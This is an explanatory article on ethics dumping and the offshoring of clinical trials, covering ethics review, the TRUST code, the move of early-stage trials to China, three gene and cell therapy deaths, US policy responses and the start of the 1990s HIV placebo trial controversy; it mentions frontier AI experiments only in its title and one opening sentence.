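# Ethics dumping and the offshoring of clinical trials, and whether frontier AI experiments could follow

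## What ethics dumping is and how research on people is reviewed

Ethics dumping means doing research in another country that the researcher's own country would prohibit, restrict or judge unethical. The research usually moves from richer countries to poorer ones. Most of the well-known cases come from medicine, where a drug company or university in one country (the home country) runs a trial on patients in another (the host country). There have also been cases in animal experiments, genetics and anthropology. Offshoring is a broader term for moving research abroad for any reason, such as cost, speed or patient numbers, and is not in itself unethical. The question of ethics dumping also arises for frontier AI experiments, meaning the training, testing or running of the most capable AI models before or without public release, because their developers can also choose where to work.

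Whether a trial counts as dumping depends on the review it would have met at home, so that review comes first.

### From protocol to inspection

A company that wants to test a new tablet for high blood pressure on patients is the trial's sponsor, meaning that it starts, manages or pays for the work. It first writes a protocol, which fixes in advance the question, the design, who may join, when a participant must stop, how doctors will measure benefit and harm, the statistics and the insurance. An investigator's brochure accompanies the protocol and collects the findings on the drug from laboratory work, animal tests and any earlier human use.

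Both documents go to an ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board, or IRB). Its members include doctors, scientists and lay people. They ask whether the risks are reasonable given what the trial could find out, whether the payments put pressure on poor people to join, and whether a patient could understand the consent form. They can approve the trial, send it back for changes or refuse it.

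A national drug regulator reviews the product, including how pure the tablets are, what dose harmed the animals, and how far below that the human dose will start. This matters most in a first-in-human trial, the first test of a new treatment on people. In the United States, the sponsor files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. This requirement applies to trials in the United States, so a company that tests its tablet only abroad needs no IND. It can still submit the results to the FDA later if the trial met accepted standards and the agency can check the data.

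A doctor then explains the trial's purpose, its risks, the alternatives and the right to leave at any time, and the patient decides whether to sign. Consent is weaker than it looks on paper when the trial is also the best medical care the patient can get. In *A survey in Mexico about ethics dumping in clinical research* (Novoa-Heckel and Bernabe, 2019), almost half of the 62 members of Mexican ethics committees surveyed thought that patients take part believing the trial is mainly meant to treat them.

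While the trial runs, the sponsor's monitors check the reported data against the patients' files. Doctors report serious side effects, and the sponsor, the committee or the regulator can stop the trial in response. Regulators may also inspect the hospitals and reject results they cannot trust. Inspectors often come only when the sponsor applies to sell the drug, after the participants have finished their part in the trial. Inspections therefore protect the data better than they protect participants, though the fear of being inspected may make the people running later trials more careful.

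Two international texts underlie most of these steps. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) sets out ethical principles for medical research on people. The association first adopted it in 1964 and last revised it in October 2024. It is not a law, though many national rules draw on it. As the American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024* (2024) summarises it, paragraph 23 calls for ethics committees that are independent enough to resist pressure, have enough money and training to do the work, know local circumstances, and have the power to suspend an ongoing trial. It also calls for international projects to be reviewed in both the sponsoring and the host country.

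Good clinical practice (GCP), which dates from 1996, is the more practical standard. It covers consent, ethics review, record-keeping and the reporting of harm. The current version, in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), has applied in the European Union since 23 July 2025, except for a second annex due on 15 January 2027. Its stated objective is to help regulators accept one another's trial data. A common standard raises minimum standards in host countries, but it also makes a trial in a cheap or lenient place worth about as much commercially as a trial at home.

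### Where the term comes from

Yves Dumont of the European Commission invented the phrase in 2013, according to Schroeder, Chatfield and colleagues (2019), in *Equitable Research Partnerships*. "Dumping" seems to come from trade, where it means selling goods abroad below the home price and so driving local producers out of business. (Free-market economists sometimes defend that as good for consumers, as Novoa-Heckel, Bernabe and Linares (2017), in *Exportation of unethical practices to low and middle income countries*, point out. Nobody has tried the equivalent defence of the ethical kind under that name.)

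The phrase entered official use with the European Commission's *Horizon 2020 Work Programme 2014-2015* (2013), a research funding plan. One of its calls for proposals, *Reducing the risk of exporting non ethical practices to third countries*, defined ethics dumping as exporting practices that "would not be accepted in Europe on ethical grounds". The Commission planned grants of around €2 million for work leading to a code of conduct. Besides protecting people, it had economic aims. It wanted research abroad to be "acceptable and exploitable in the EU" and hoped for a "level playing field" in research.

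The money went to a project called TRUST, whose researchers wrote the code of conduct now known as the TRUST Code. They gathered cases through consultations and an open competition. Schroeder, Chatfield and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics Dumping*, give the three criteria that each case had to meet:

- The project was an international collaboration in a low- or middle-income country, with at least one partner from a high-income country.
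- It included an activity that the high-income researcher's home country would consider unethical, prohibit or severely restrict.
- It harmed or exploited participants, local researchers, communities, institutions, animals or the environment.

The Commission's one-line definition leaves out the requirement of harm or exploitation, but that requirement matters a lot in the hard cases below.

Some dumping is deliberate. In 2013 the British press reported that a neuroscientist at a British university was running experiments on wild-caught primates in Nairobi, and he accepted that Britain would not have allowed them. Other researchers do it unknowingly. A visitor from a country where sex work is legal may study sex workers in Kenya, where it is not, and expose them to the police by being seen with them or by losing control of the data. The Biologist's *What is ethics dumping?* adds a third group,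 people who knowingly lower their standards because they believe they are helping. The motive makes no difference to the person harmed, but it affects the remedy. Training and local partners can correct ignorance, but they will not stop someone who knows the rules and goes abroad to avoid them.

### Three differences a sponsor can use

The clearest difference is in the rules. Suppose a company wants to give healthy volunteers a new painkiller for three months. Its home regulator requires six months of animal tests first, while the host country's regulator requires three. The company can run the trial abroad after half as much animal testing, without deceiving anyone or breaking any law. The volunteers then take a risk that the home regulator considered too high.

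*Implementation of data protection laws in the European Union and in California* (Yom-Tov and Ofran, 2022) provides at best suggestive evidence that sponsors move trials to countries with weaker data protection laws. The study covered 249,387 trials registered between 2011 and mid-2021. After the EU's data protection regulation took effect in May 2018, new early-stage trials rose significantly above their earlier trend in countries without comparable laws. Industry-funded trials there grew by 18%. The EU and the United States saw no significant change in new early-stage trials and no growth in industry-funded ones. The growth elsewhere was larger in countries with fewer civil liberties (a correlation of −0.48). Yom-Tov and Ofran acknowledge that they cannot prove the cause, and a country whose own drug industry was growing in those years would show the same pattern. They also counted the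 United States as protected from 2018 because of a Californian law that took effect only in 2020.

In other cases, countries have the same rules but enforce them differently. Suppose two countries have written GCP into law in identical words. A company tests an asthma inhaler in the one where an ethics committee of six unpaid members receives forty protocols a month and inspectors visit one hospital in two hundred. Staff there give patients the first dose, collect their consent signatures a week later and backdate the forms. Both countries forbid this, but only the one with stronger enforcement would have caught it.

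There is better evidence for this kind of gap, at least as something sponsors could exploit. Schroeder and colleagues describe ethics committees in poorer countries as often short of staff and money. They also report complaints from Kenyan committee chairs about foreign researchers who demand quick approval, or who say local approval is unnecessary because a committee at home has already approved the study. *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions* (Liao, Ma and Lei, 2023) found that committees at some smaller and private hospitals in China lacked expertise and gave way to investors. It also found that China's research rules lacked adequate penalties until a scandal in 2018.

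The remaining difference is medical rather than legal. The standard of care is the treatment patients would normally receive, which may mean the best proven anywhere or whatever the local clinic has. Suppose that over the length of the blood pressure trial, 10% of untreated patients have a stroke, against 6% on an existing drug and 5% on the new one. No home committee would let the company leave patients untreated, because there is no equipoise, meaning real disagreement among experts about which arm of the trial is better for participants. So the company has to show that its tablet works better than the old drug, and detecting a difference of one percentage point takes more than 8,000 patients in each arm (at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power). In a district whose clinics stock no blood pressure drugs, a committee may accept a dummy pill as the comparison. The difference is then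 five points, and about 430 patients per arm are enough.

Of the 430 people on the dummy pill, 43 will have a stroke, compared with 26 if they had received the old drug. Whether the company has wronged the 17 additional people who have strokes depends on the baseline. They went without an effective treatment that patients in the home country receive, but they were no worse off than their neighbours outside the trial, who get no treatment either. The host country's health ministry also learns whether the new tablet is better than no treatment. In the 1990s, doctors and ethicists argued over whether placebo trials of HIV treatment in pregnancy wronged participants in this way.

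### Two hard examples

Suppose a Swedish university wants to know whether its malaria vaccine prevents natural infection. Moving the trial abroad is ordinary offshoring, because it has to run somewhere with malaria. Read literally, the definition could still count this as ethics dumping, since a Swedish committee would refuse the same trial in Stockholm, where there is no malaria and participants would take the risk for no benefit. It is more useful to ask whether the committee would approve the protocol if Sweden had malaria. Parts of the protocol could still fail that test, such as a control group without bed nets or a consent form that nobody translated.

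One of the TRUST cases is roughly the reverse. A drug company planned to test an Ebola vaccine on 200 adults and 200 children in an African country that had recorded no Ebola, and suspended the trial after public protest. Schroeder and colleagues object that the trial had no relevance there and no possible benefit. This seems to be their weaker complaint, because an early trial measures safety and immune response, which doesn't require an outbreak. Canadians also volunteered for an early Ebola vaccine trial in a country without Ebola. The complaint about consent is much stronger, because the leaflet led people to think they would receive a working vaccine when it was only a candidate.

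The other hard example is a study that the home country bans for reasons the host country rejects. Germany forbids research that destroys human embryos, while Britain licenses some of it. If a German biologist moves to London to do this research, her work fits the one-line definition because her own country prohibits it, but hardly anyone would call it dumping. The TRUST criteria exclude it because Britain is rich. If she moved her laboratory to a middle-income country with the same licensing system, that exemption would no longer apply, and only the requirement of harm or exploitation would remain. Someone who believes that an embryo has a right to life would say that the research harms a victim, and the definition cannot settle whether an embryo counts as one.

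### Whose standard should decide

Applying the home country's standard everywhere would stop the painkiller trial, but it would also let a country without a disease decide how much risk a country with it may take. Suppose a vaccine causes a dangerous reaction in 1 child in 10,000, and the disease kills 1 child in 200 in the host country and almost none at home. The home committee should refuse the trial for its own children but not for the host country's. Leaving every decision to the host country would mean that only a committee of six overworked volunteers protects the asthma patients. The Declaration of Helsinki requires review in both countries, so either can refuse a trial. This guards against a weak committee, but it also means that any ban in the home country blocks trials abroad.

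Schroeder and colleagues look for an ethical standard that belongs to neither the researchers nor the host. Under their own code, researchers should not impose different ethical values on the host, but if all values were local, the code could not bind anyone. They use an argument from the philosopher Bernard Williams against strict relativism, which is that "live and let live" is itself a claim about how every society ought to treat the others, and relativists reject claims of that kind. They then propose that fairness, respect, care and honesty are part of the concept of morality itself, though each culture can spell them out differently, and that this proposal stands until someone finds a solid counterexample. They accept such a counterexample to a rival list of principles in medical ethics, because on one reading Buddhist ethics has no place for respect for individual autonomy.

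Even if they are right, such general values settle only the easy cases. Backdating a consent form is dishonest anywhere, but in the disputes over embryos and placebos, both sides can appeal to the value of care.

Whether a home country's research rule should apply abroad depends on its purpose. If the rule protects participants from a danger, people abroad who face the same danger have the same claim to protection, unless local disease changes the balance of risks and benefits. The host country's own reviewers have the better claim to decide if the rule expresses a moral view that people there reasonably reject, provided the reviewers are able and free to refuse a study. Host countries do sometimes refuse. Liao and colleagues report that China's National Health Commission stopped a human head transplant trial planned by the Italian surgeon Sergio Canavero, who had found a partner in Harbin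 after his university in Turin dismissed him over the plan.

### Objections to the concept

The most common complaint about the term is that it is used too broadly. The Economist applies it even to experiments that the home country might permit, if the researchers carry them out in a way that people at home would frown on. Novoa-Heckel and colleagues call for a clearer definition, but their table of dumping practices includes lower costs, faster recruitment and a higher prevalence of disease, with antibiotic trials for diarrhoea in northern Mexico as an example. They add that not everything in the table is unethical, but in that case much of it is just offshoring.

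The TRUST researchers have a similar problem. Schroeder and colleagues sort 28 cases into six categories, but the definition describes only one of them, double standards. The others are patronising conduct, unfair shares of benefits and burdens, culturally inappropriate conduct, lack of due diligence and lack of transparency. In one example of culturally inappropriate conduct, a Kenyan community refused to join a study because its workers wore the medical emblem of snakes around a rod, which people there took for a sign of the Devil. Wearing it was careless, but it doesn't fit the definition because no home country bans the emblem. Another case concerns a genetically modified banana meant for Uganda, but the human feeding trial took place among students in the United States.

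Yom-Tov and Ofran suggest that the definition of ethics dumping should also include wealthy places that host trials but have lax protections. Hong Kong was among the places where trials increased most in their data.

Nobody knows how often ethics dumping happens. The TRUST team looked specifically for bad cases, so its findings show that the practice exists but not what share of international research it makes up. Opinion in host countries is mixed. In the survey by Novoa-Heckel and Bernabe, over 80% of the Mexican committee members called clinical research in their country ethical, yet nearly half agreed, after reading a short definition, that ethics dumping occurred there. Only about 20% said they could give an example. Two thirds wanted foreign sponsors to provide more benefits to Mexican patients and their communities in return for access to those patients.

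## How drug trials moved abroad, from the 1990s to China's early-stage trials

Between 1990 and 1999, the number of doctors running drug trials outside the United States under an investigational new drug application (IND) rose from 271 to 4,458, and the number of countries they worked in rose from 28 to 79. These counts come from a 2001 report by the Inspector General of the US health department, whose office audits the FDA. *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), from the same office, found that 80% of the drug applications the FDA approved in the 2008 fiscal year included foreign data, and that more than half of all participants and trial sites were abroad. FDA inspectors visited 1.9% of the American sites and 0.7% of the foreign ones.

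Contract research firms made much of this growth possible. A company that wanted patients in Poland, Argentina and Thailand could pay one firm to find the hospitals, translate the consent forms and handle three sets of import rules. Thomas Bodenheimer reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2000 that academic medical centres received 80% of the industry's spending on trials in 1991 but 40% in 1998, as commercial firms took over the work. A firm that sells fast recruitment has a reason to keep adding countries where recruitment is fast. Seth Glickman and colleagues reported in *Ethical and Scientific Implications of the Globalization of Clinical Research* (2009) that by late 2007 the 20 largest American drug companies were running 157 of their 509 late-stage trials entirely outside the United States.

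In October 2008, a new FDA rule changed the conditions for accepting results from foreign trials run without an IND. Previously, a trial had to follow the Declaration of Helsinki or the host country's law, whichever protected participants better. The new rule instead required trials to follow GCP, including review by an independent ethics committee, and required that the FDA be able to inspect the site to check the data if it thought that necessary. Critics objected because the Declaration restricts the use of placebos and GCP mostly doesn't address it.

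The rule's importance is easy to overstate. It probably made companies more confident that the FDA would accept early foreign data, but it can't explain the growth before it, and the Inspector General's figure of 80% is for a fiscal year that ended weeks before the rule took effect. Thomas Bollyky of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told a House of Representatives subcommittee in July 2026 that the rule helped to open the door to studies abroad. His testimony, *Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation* (Bollyky, 2026), is the fullest recent account of the shift to China.

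### Cost, speed, patients and review

Cost is the most obvious reason to go abroad. Glickman and colleagues reported that a first-rate hospital in India, which had a trial boom of its own, charged less than a tenth as much per patient as a second-tier American one. For China, Bollyky gives a smaller but still large saving. Early-stage trials there cost a third to half as much as in the United States and run three to five times faster. (He takes these figures from articles by Yanzhong Huang, a global health expert, and Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, so they are better read as informed estimates than as measurements.)

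Suppose a small company has a cancer drug whose first trial would take 18 months and cost $6 million in Boston. By Bollyky's figures, the same trial in Shanghai would take about four to six months and cost $2 million to $3 million. The company would know whether the drug worked a year before a rival that stayed in Boston, and could sign a licensing deal before its money ran out.

Trials in China are fast partly because the country has many untreated patients, and specialised hospitals that can each enrol hundreds of them. Sponsors prefer untreated patients because earlier drugs can change a disease and make a new drug's effect harder to see. In rich countries, most cancer patients have already had several drugs by the time they join an early trial. Some of China's untreated patients have only just been diagnosed, but others could not afford the standard drug. Sponsors who enrol this second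 group benefit from their lack of care, which revives the dispute over what standard of care trial participants should receive.

Lighter review is the cause that matters for ethics dumping, but its effect is harder to separate from those of the other causes. The regulators' deadlines explain little of China's speed advantage. Since 2018, China's regulator has had 60 working days to object to a trial, and in 2025 it cut this to 30 for some new drugs. On paper, that is at least as long as the FDA's 30-day wait. More of the delay in the United States comes before the filing, while the company finishes its animal studies and makes the drug to the FDA's standard. Chinese developers get from early research to that filing 50% to 70% faster than developers elsewhere, according to PharmaVoice, a trade publication. A regulator that asks for less animal data would shorten this stage, but so would cheaper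 laboratories and faster manufacturers.

American review may also drive companies away by being unpredictable rather than strict. Charlie Paterson, a consultant quoted in Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Reaffirms GCP Standards Amid Growing Concerns Over Foreign Clinical Trial Data* (2026), said that after the FDA lost many staff in 2025, its divisions lacked experts to advise on new methods, so they gave more cautious guidance and stopped more trials before they began. Companies then turned to regulators in Europe, Japan and Canada, which are not considered lax. Bollyky put staffing at the FDA's two main drug review centres 18% and 16% below its level at the start of the 2025 fiscal year.

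These causes usually occur together, so it's hard to tell from a rise in a country's trial numbers alone which of them produced it. Yom-Tov and Ofran's study of data protection laws at least compared countries before and after a legal change, but it concerned privacy rather than safety. More direct evidence comes from China, which has two routes into human testing with different reviewers.

### China's two routes into human testing

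Trials in China ordinarily go through the National Medical Products Administration, the country's drug regulator. In 2015 the government let foreign companies include Chinese hospitals in multi-country trials, and it cracked down on falsified data. In 2017 China joined the international body that issues GCP. From 2018 the regulator cut its approval time for new trials from years to months and then to weeks, partly by letting companies start if it had not objected by the deadline. The reforms made Chinese trials faster to start and, at least in the written rules, stricter. Without the stricter rules, the data would have been of little use to a company that wanted American approval.

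The state also subsidized growth. Bollyky lists tax holidays, cheap loans, discounted land and biotech hubs under the industrial plan Made in China 2025, along with reports of laxer rules for some animal and gene-editing research. By his figures, China's share of the clinical trials started worldwide each year rose from 1% in 2009 to about 30% in 2024. The starting point varies with which trials are counted, and a National Bureau of Economic Research report cited by BioSpace puts China's share at just under 8% in 2010. McCarthy's *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* cites a survey that puts it at 32% in 2025, compared with 35% for the United States.

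Most of this is probably not offshoring. A trial that a Chinese company runs in its own city counts towards China's share, though nobody moved it there. Thomas Hwang, a physician at Harvard Medical School, submitted evidence on this point to the same House hearing. *Advancing Innovation in Early-Stage Clinical Trials* (Hwang, 2026) reports that the United States and the European Union together had nearly 90% of early-stage cancer trials in 2015 and about half in 2023, counting only those two and China. The number of trials in America and Europe stayed about the same, so their share fell mainly because China added trials.

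Hwang's team did find some change in where first-in-human studies were run for cancer drugs that later won FDA approval. In its preliminary figures, the share of these studies with at least one American site fell from 98% for drugs approved in 2018–2021 to 88% for those approved in 2022–2025, while the share with a Chinese site rose from 6% to 12%. These changes are much smaller than the headline share suggests.

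The second route is the investigator-initiated trial. A hospital and its doctors start the study, the hospital's ethics committee approves it, and health authorities rather than the drug regulator oversee it. Other countries allow similar trials, which are useful for rare diseases that no company expects to profit from. In China, though, companies have also paid for such trials to get early results in people. Cross (2026) writes in *Three deaths in China shake trust* that many American biotech leaders envy the system.

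According to a Chinese analysis that McCarthy cites, more than a thousand investigator-initiated trials of cell and gene therapies have enrolled over 30,000 people since 2015, twice as many as the trials that the national regulator oversaw. Wages and the supply of patients are similar for both kinds of trial, so this is some evidence that lighter review attracts trials. The evidence is not conclusive, because many hospital doctors would run small studies whatever the rules for companies.

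A better test came on 1 May 2026, when a government regulation known as Order 818 took effect. It requires a strict filing procedure for investigator-initiated trials in fields such as gene editing and cell therapy, and introduces public disclosure and heavy penalties. Companies that use the new route must work with top-grade hospitals, and they can't charge patients until the treatment has passed an initial test of safety and benefit. Costs and the pool of patients did not change that month, but Caixin Global (2026) reported in August that most advanced investigator-initiated trials had halted, that thousands of projects were waiting for approval, and that none of the 93 studies registered by then involved gene editing.

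This seems to be the strongest evidence here that review affects whether and where companies test, at least for gene and cell therapies. But after less than four months, it is too early to tell a queue at a new office from a lasting fall in trials, and the people who call the rules too stringent work in the industry that has to follow them. It would be clearer once the waiting projects either start in China, move to a third country or are abandoned.

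### Why the FDA finds out late

In a hypothetical case, an American company licenses an antibody from a Shanghai firm whose partner hospital has already given it to 25 patients. That trial didn't require an IND, so nobody told the FDA about it. The agency first learns of the 25 patients when the American company asks to start a trial in Boston. If the FDA discovers that three patients suffered liver damage and that the doctors never warned the others, it can reject the Chinese data or block the Boston trial, but the 25 patients have already had the drug. Bollyky notes in his testimony that by then any harm or ethical failure is "no longer reversible".

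The threat of rejection should make some sponsors more careful, but only those who expect to apply for approval in the United States. Most drugs that enter early trials never reach that stage. If a drug fails badly in its first patients, the company may have no reason to send the FDA anything, so the agency probably never hears about some of the worst trials.

Inspections do little to close this gap. Bollyky cites a study of 2,732 GCP inspections that the FDA carried out between January 2016 and July 2023, of which 20 were in China and 2,541 in the United States. Inspectors go where the data in an application came from, so part of the difference reflects how few applications to the FDA relied on Chinese trials in those years. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation if more than half of all trial sites were already abroad in 2008. The US Government Accountability Office counted 46 inspections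 in China between the 2012 fiscal year and March 2023, or about four a year. By 2024, China was registering more than 5,000 trials a year.

The FDA can nonetheless inspect trials in China, and it has had an office in Beijing since 2008. Before it approved the cancer drug penpulimab in April 2025, it inspected three investigators from a trial run entirely in China, according to *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data*, an analysis by the law firm Goodwin. Goodwin also reports that many sponsors now wonder whether China will restrict such inspections in response to American pressure.

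"Ethics dumping" and "offshoring" do not describe licensing deals like the one in the example. A company that buys a drug after its Chinese trial has ended has not moved any research, but it gets the same savings as if it had, and its money rewards whoever ran the trial. Chinese firms signed 81 such deals in the first half of 2026, worth roughly $110 billion according to Caixin Global. A rule on which data the FDA accepts would cover these deals, unlike a rule on where American companies run their trials.

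### Three deaths in gene and cell therapy trials

In July 2026, *Science* and the website Retraction Watch published an investigation into the death of a six-year-old girl in Shanghai. She had a mutation that slowed her development, and her parents paid $860,000 towards a gene-editing treatment made for her alone. In March 2025, doctors at Xinhua Hospital infused trillions of viruses carrying the gene editor into her spinal fluid. She was the first person to receive a gene-editing therapy directed at the brain, and she died of a severe immune reaction seven days later (Borrell 2026, *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy*). The hospital treated her under a provision that did not require approval from national regulators.

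The hospital's committee approved the treatment before it had toxicology results, which later showed liver and kidney damage in monkeys given similar treatments. The consent form did not mention that the girl could die. *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry* (Qiu, 2026) summarises these findings, which come from the original investigation and a later inquiry by the Shanghai government. The parents also had recordings in which, according to *Science*, the lead scientist assured them there would be no safety catastrophes.

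The hospital's ethics board concluded that the treatment had definitely caused the death. In September 2025 a district health department fined the hospital about $3,600, less than 0.5% of what the parents had paid. Five months later the scientist's team published its animal research in *Nature* without mentioning the girl. *Nature* said that nobody had told it about a human trial. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* reports that the scientist lost his post only in November 2026, after the government inquiry.

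One month before the girl's treatment, doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby known as KJ a gene-editing treatment that was also designed for a single patient. They needed an IND, and the FDA cleared it within about a week, so national review can be quick even for a treatment that nobody has tried before. A reviewer would also have noticed that the girl's disease, unlike KJ's, was not life-threatening, so she had far more to lose from an untested therapy.

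Two other deaths came to light in August. One was a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, who had died in 2025 in a gene-editing trial run by the Shanghai company HuidaGene. His death went undisclosed for more than a year, and the team included the case in a paper in *Cell* in October 2026. The other was a man in his fifties with scleroderma, an autoimmune disease, who died in March 2026 after receiving a cell therapy from the company RiboX. The FDA cleared the same therapy for trials in the United States in early August. According to PharmaVoice, RiboX said the agency knew about the death because the company had reported it in its investigational new drug application.

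RiboX's reply fairly answers the charge that the company deceived the FDA, but it doesn't help doctors running similar trials elsewhere. They could not have known about any deaths, because Chinese rules at the time required hospitals to report them to ethics committees and regulators, not to the public. The American system is not fully open either, and Hwang wants Congress to make the FDA publish its reasons for halting early trials.

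In the Shanghai case, the consent form and the early approval are better evidence of weak review than the death, which does not prove it on its own. Hwang lists earlier disasters, including six healthy volunteers who suffered severe inflammation within 90 minutes of a first dose in 2006 and four children who died in a gene therapy trial. National regulators had authorised those trials. Kiran Musunuru, one of the scientists behind KJ's treatment, knew of both Chinese gene-editing trials early on and told Cross that he remembered thinking "this isn't going to end well".

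Nobody knows how common such failures are. Several researchers told Qiu that Chinese hospitals often fail to disclose serious side effects, and the founder of a patient organisation said she had come across other unreported deaths. These accounts are plausible, but anonymous interviews can't show how often this happens. The Chinese Society of Gene & Cell Therapy responded that the case showed the need for sound animal evidence and prompt reporting, according to CRISPR Medicine News' *Brain-directed gene editing ends in death*. It pointed to Order 818 as the remedy, but all three patients died before the order took effect.

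Chinese institutions and developers ran all three trials, so the trials were not ethics dumping. But they show how little protection participants could have expected if a foreign company had used the same route before May 2026.

### The American response

On 20 August 2026, Republican Representatives John Moolenaar and Ben Cline wrote to the acting head of the FDA, asking the agency to refuse Chinese data in any application unless it had inspected the trial site in person during the previous 12 months. They also asked for a public assessment of how far American drug development relies on Chinese trials. The FDA carries out about four such inspections a year, so the first request would exclude nearly all Chinese data unless the agency hired many more inspectors.

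Some in Congress wanted to go further. In June the House had passed a non-binding measure against accepting any trial data from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and it was awaiting Senate action when the letter went out. Such a ban would remove the American financial reward for careful trials as well as careless ones, so a Chinese hospital that met GCP would lose one of its main reasons for doing so. Many trials would continue for the Chinese market, with no prospect of an FDA visit.

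Another House inquiry concerns consent, particularly in trials at military hospitals and in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. BioCentury's *Thin evidence underpins Congress' probe of China trial consent* (2026) argues that the inquiry rests on little evidence and that its ethical concerns are not unique to China. It appeared in June, before the three deaths became public. The deaths strengthen concerns about consent and disclosure in experimental gene therapy, but they are not evidence about what happened in Xinjiang.

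Four senior FDA officials gave the agency's view on 2 September, in a statement that did not name China. They wrote that GCP applies wherever a trial takes place and that the agency may refuse data it cannot verify. They promised more foreign inspections, including of early-stage trials, and more publicity when a site denies access or attaches conditions to it. They were especially worried about early trials in places where political conditions or human rights abuses make free consent doubtful. They said sponsors planning to rely on such data, or on sites the FDA had been unable to inspect, should "think again".

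Applied Clinical Trials reports three reasons the officials gave for concern about the growth of foreign trials: the results may not apply to American patients, Americans lose the chance to join trials of new treatments, and foreign sites are harder and costlier to inspect. The first two reasons concern Americans, so participants abroad would benefit mainly from action on the third, and only if inspectors came early. The FDA could therefore help them more by extending inspections to early-stage trials than by refusing data later, although it would still have to learn that a trial existed.

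Meanwhile, the US government has tried to bring early trials home by making them quicker. *HHS, responding to China's rise, moves to fast-track early drug research* (Gardner, 2026) describes reforms that the health department planned in June to attract companies that would otherwise start trials overseas. The department hopes the reforms, called Operation TrialBlazer, will shorten early development by as much as a year. The FDA has also proposed halving the application fee, from October 2027, for drugs with at least one early trial anchored in the United States.

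Two of the proposals would change who reviews a trial. The first is a pilot programme in which approved research institutions would help sponsors write the protocols for first-in-human trials, review them and send recommendations to the FDA. Hwang thinks the idea deserves consideration, but he warns that an institution could review work its own staff had helped to design, or come to depend on fees from one large sponsor. He would keep the riskiest trials with the FDA. The second, in the FDA's budget report for 2027, is a notification pathway modelled partly on China's investigator-initiated trials, although some officials were warning companies about the Chinese system at the time.

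That isn't necessarily hypocritical, because some of China's speed comes from features that don't harm participants. But this is how competition between countries over trial review could lower standards without any company breaking a rule. If one country attracts trials by requiring less evidence before the first dose, others have a reason to require less too.

### Australia, good data and the countries without trials

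Australia's process for starting early clinical trials is short but keeps important safeguards. Sponsors can begin many early trials once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the national regulator, which does not assess the drug first. The regulator can still inspect or stop a trial. Bollyky recommends a narrow American version for lower-risk early trials and for drugs built on technology that reviewers know well. He also praises Australia's work on a single national application system, which would save time without removing any checks.

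In outline this is close to the Chinese route that the Shanghai hospital used, since in both a local committee decides before any national drug regulator has examined the treatment. What differs is how independent and expert the committee is, and whether the regulator is likely to step in. A notification scheme therefore puts most of the weight on the ethics committee. It may work well for a new version of a familiar antibody and badly for the first gene editor sent into a child's brain. (Australia's popularity doesn't isolate the effect of review either, because the country also refunds a good part of small companies' research costs.)

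There is also good evidence that much Chinese research is sound. The FDA officials wrote that many foreign institutions produce data "of the highest quality" and that the agency relies on it. In Hwang's unpublished analysis of cancer drugs approved in the United States, Europe or Japan since 2019, about one in ten came from China. Of these, 37% scored as offering substantial clinical benefit on a European scale, compared with 16% of the others. He also cites a rise in the number of internationally accredited ethics committees in China, from 4 in 2009 to 82 in 2022.

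The comparison of drugs is good news for patients, but it is weaker evidence of how well trials treat their participants. The drugs that reach Western regulators are the best of thousands, and a trial can produce accurate data about a valuable drug even if its consent form is misleading. Hwang also cites a review of randomised cancer drug trials that Chinese ethics committees authorised between 2016 and 2021, in which about one in eight gave the control group worse treatment than local guidelines recommended. Those patients' care fell below even the lower of the two possible standards, so it is hard to defend by arguing that they were no worse off than their neighbours.

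Another reply is that most of the world has too few trials. A December 2026 study in *Nature*, led by Lou Wen of Nankai University, covered 78,117 randomised trials in 180 countries over 25 years. The Global South bears 98.4% of the burden of maternal and newborn disease, but 59% of the participants in trials on those diseases came from the Global North, according to 张 and 栗's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *我国科学家量化证实全球临床试验资源分布不均* (2026). In heart disease trials, 71.9% of participants lived in high-income countries, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *全球临床研究仍由少数国家主导* (2026).

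These figures are compatible with China's 30% share of new trials because they count people over a quarter of a century, and many Chinese trials are recent and small, while a large late-stage trial can enrol thousands. They also support an important argument for running trials abroad. A drug tested only in rich countries may work differently where patients are younger, have other infections or cannot reach a hospital for monitoring, so a newborn in a poor country can be harmed by a lack of trials as well as by a bad one.

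The study also found that differences between countries accounted for 88.9% of the inequality in participation relative to disease, and differences between diseases for only 3.4%. Lou attributes this to the lack of research capacity in the South, which persisted even where donors had paid for work on particular diseases such as malaria. The countries with the weakest review committees have very few trials, so weak review is not enough to attract sponsors. Sponsors need good hospitals, trained staff and data that a regulator will accept, and leniency probably matters most when they choose among countries that offer all of these.

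## Placebo trials of HIV treatment in pregnancy, 1994 to 1999

In February 1994, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced that the drug zidovudine (AZT) could prevent most transmission of HIV from pregnant women to their babies. The evidence came from ACTG 076, a trial in the United States and France that randomly assigned 477 pregnant women with HIV to zidovudine or a placebo. Women on the drug started it between the 14th and 34th week of pregnancy, took it five times a day and received it through a drip during labour. Their babies then took it as a syrup for six weeks. *Reduction of maternal-infant transmission of human immunodeficiency virus type 1* (Connor, Sperling and colleagues, 1994) reported that 8.3% of babies in the zidovudine group had HIV, compared with 25.5% in the placebo group.

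The placebo in this trial caused little controversy, because nobody yet knew of a treatment that worked. When the first results came in, the researchers stopped enrolling women and offered zidovudine to those in the placebo group who had not yet given birth. The drug soon became standard care in the United States.

The ACTG 076 regimen was much harder to use in the poorer countries where most infected babies were born. The full course cost about $800 per woman. Many women there first saw a clinic late in pregnancy, many delivery rooms had no intravenous drips, and breastfeeding could infect a baby whom the drug had protected at birth. A shorter course might avoid some of these problems, but ACTG 076 had tested the three stages of treatment only together. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention noted in *Zidovudine for the Prevention of HIV Transmission from Mother to Infant* (1994)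 that the effect of treating at only one or two of the stages was unknown.

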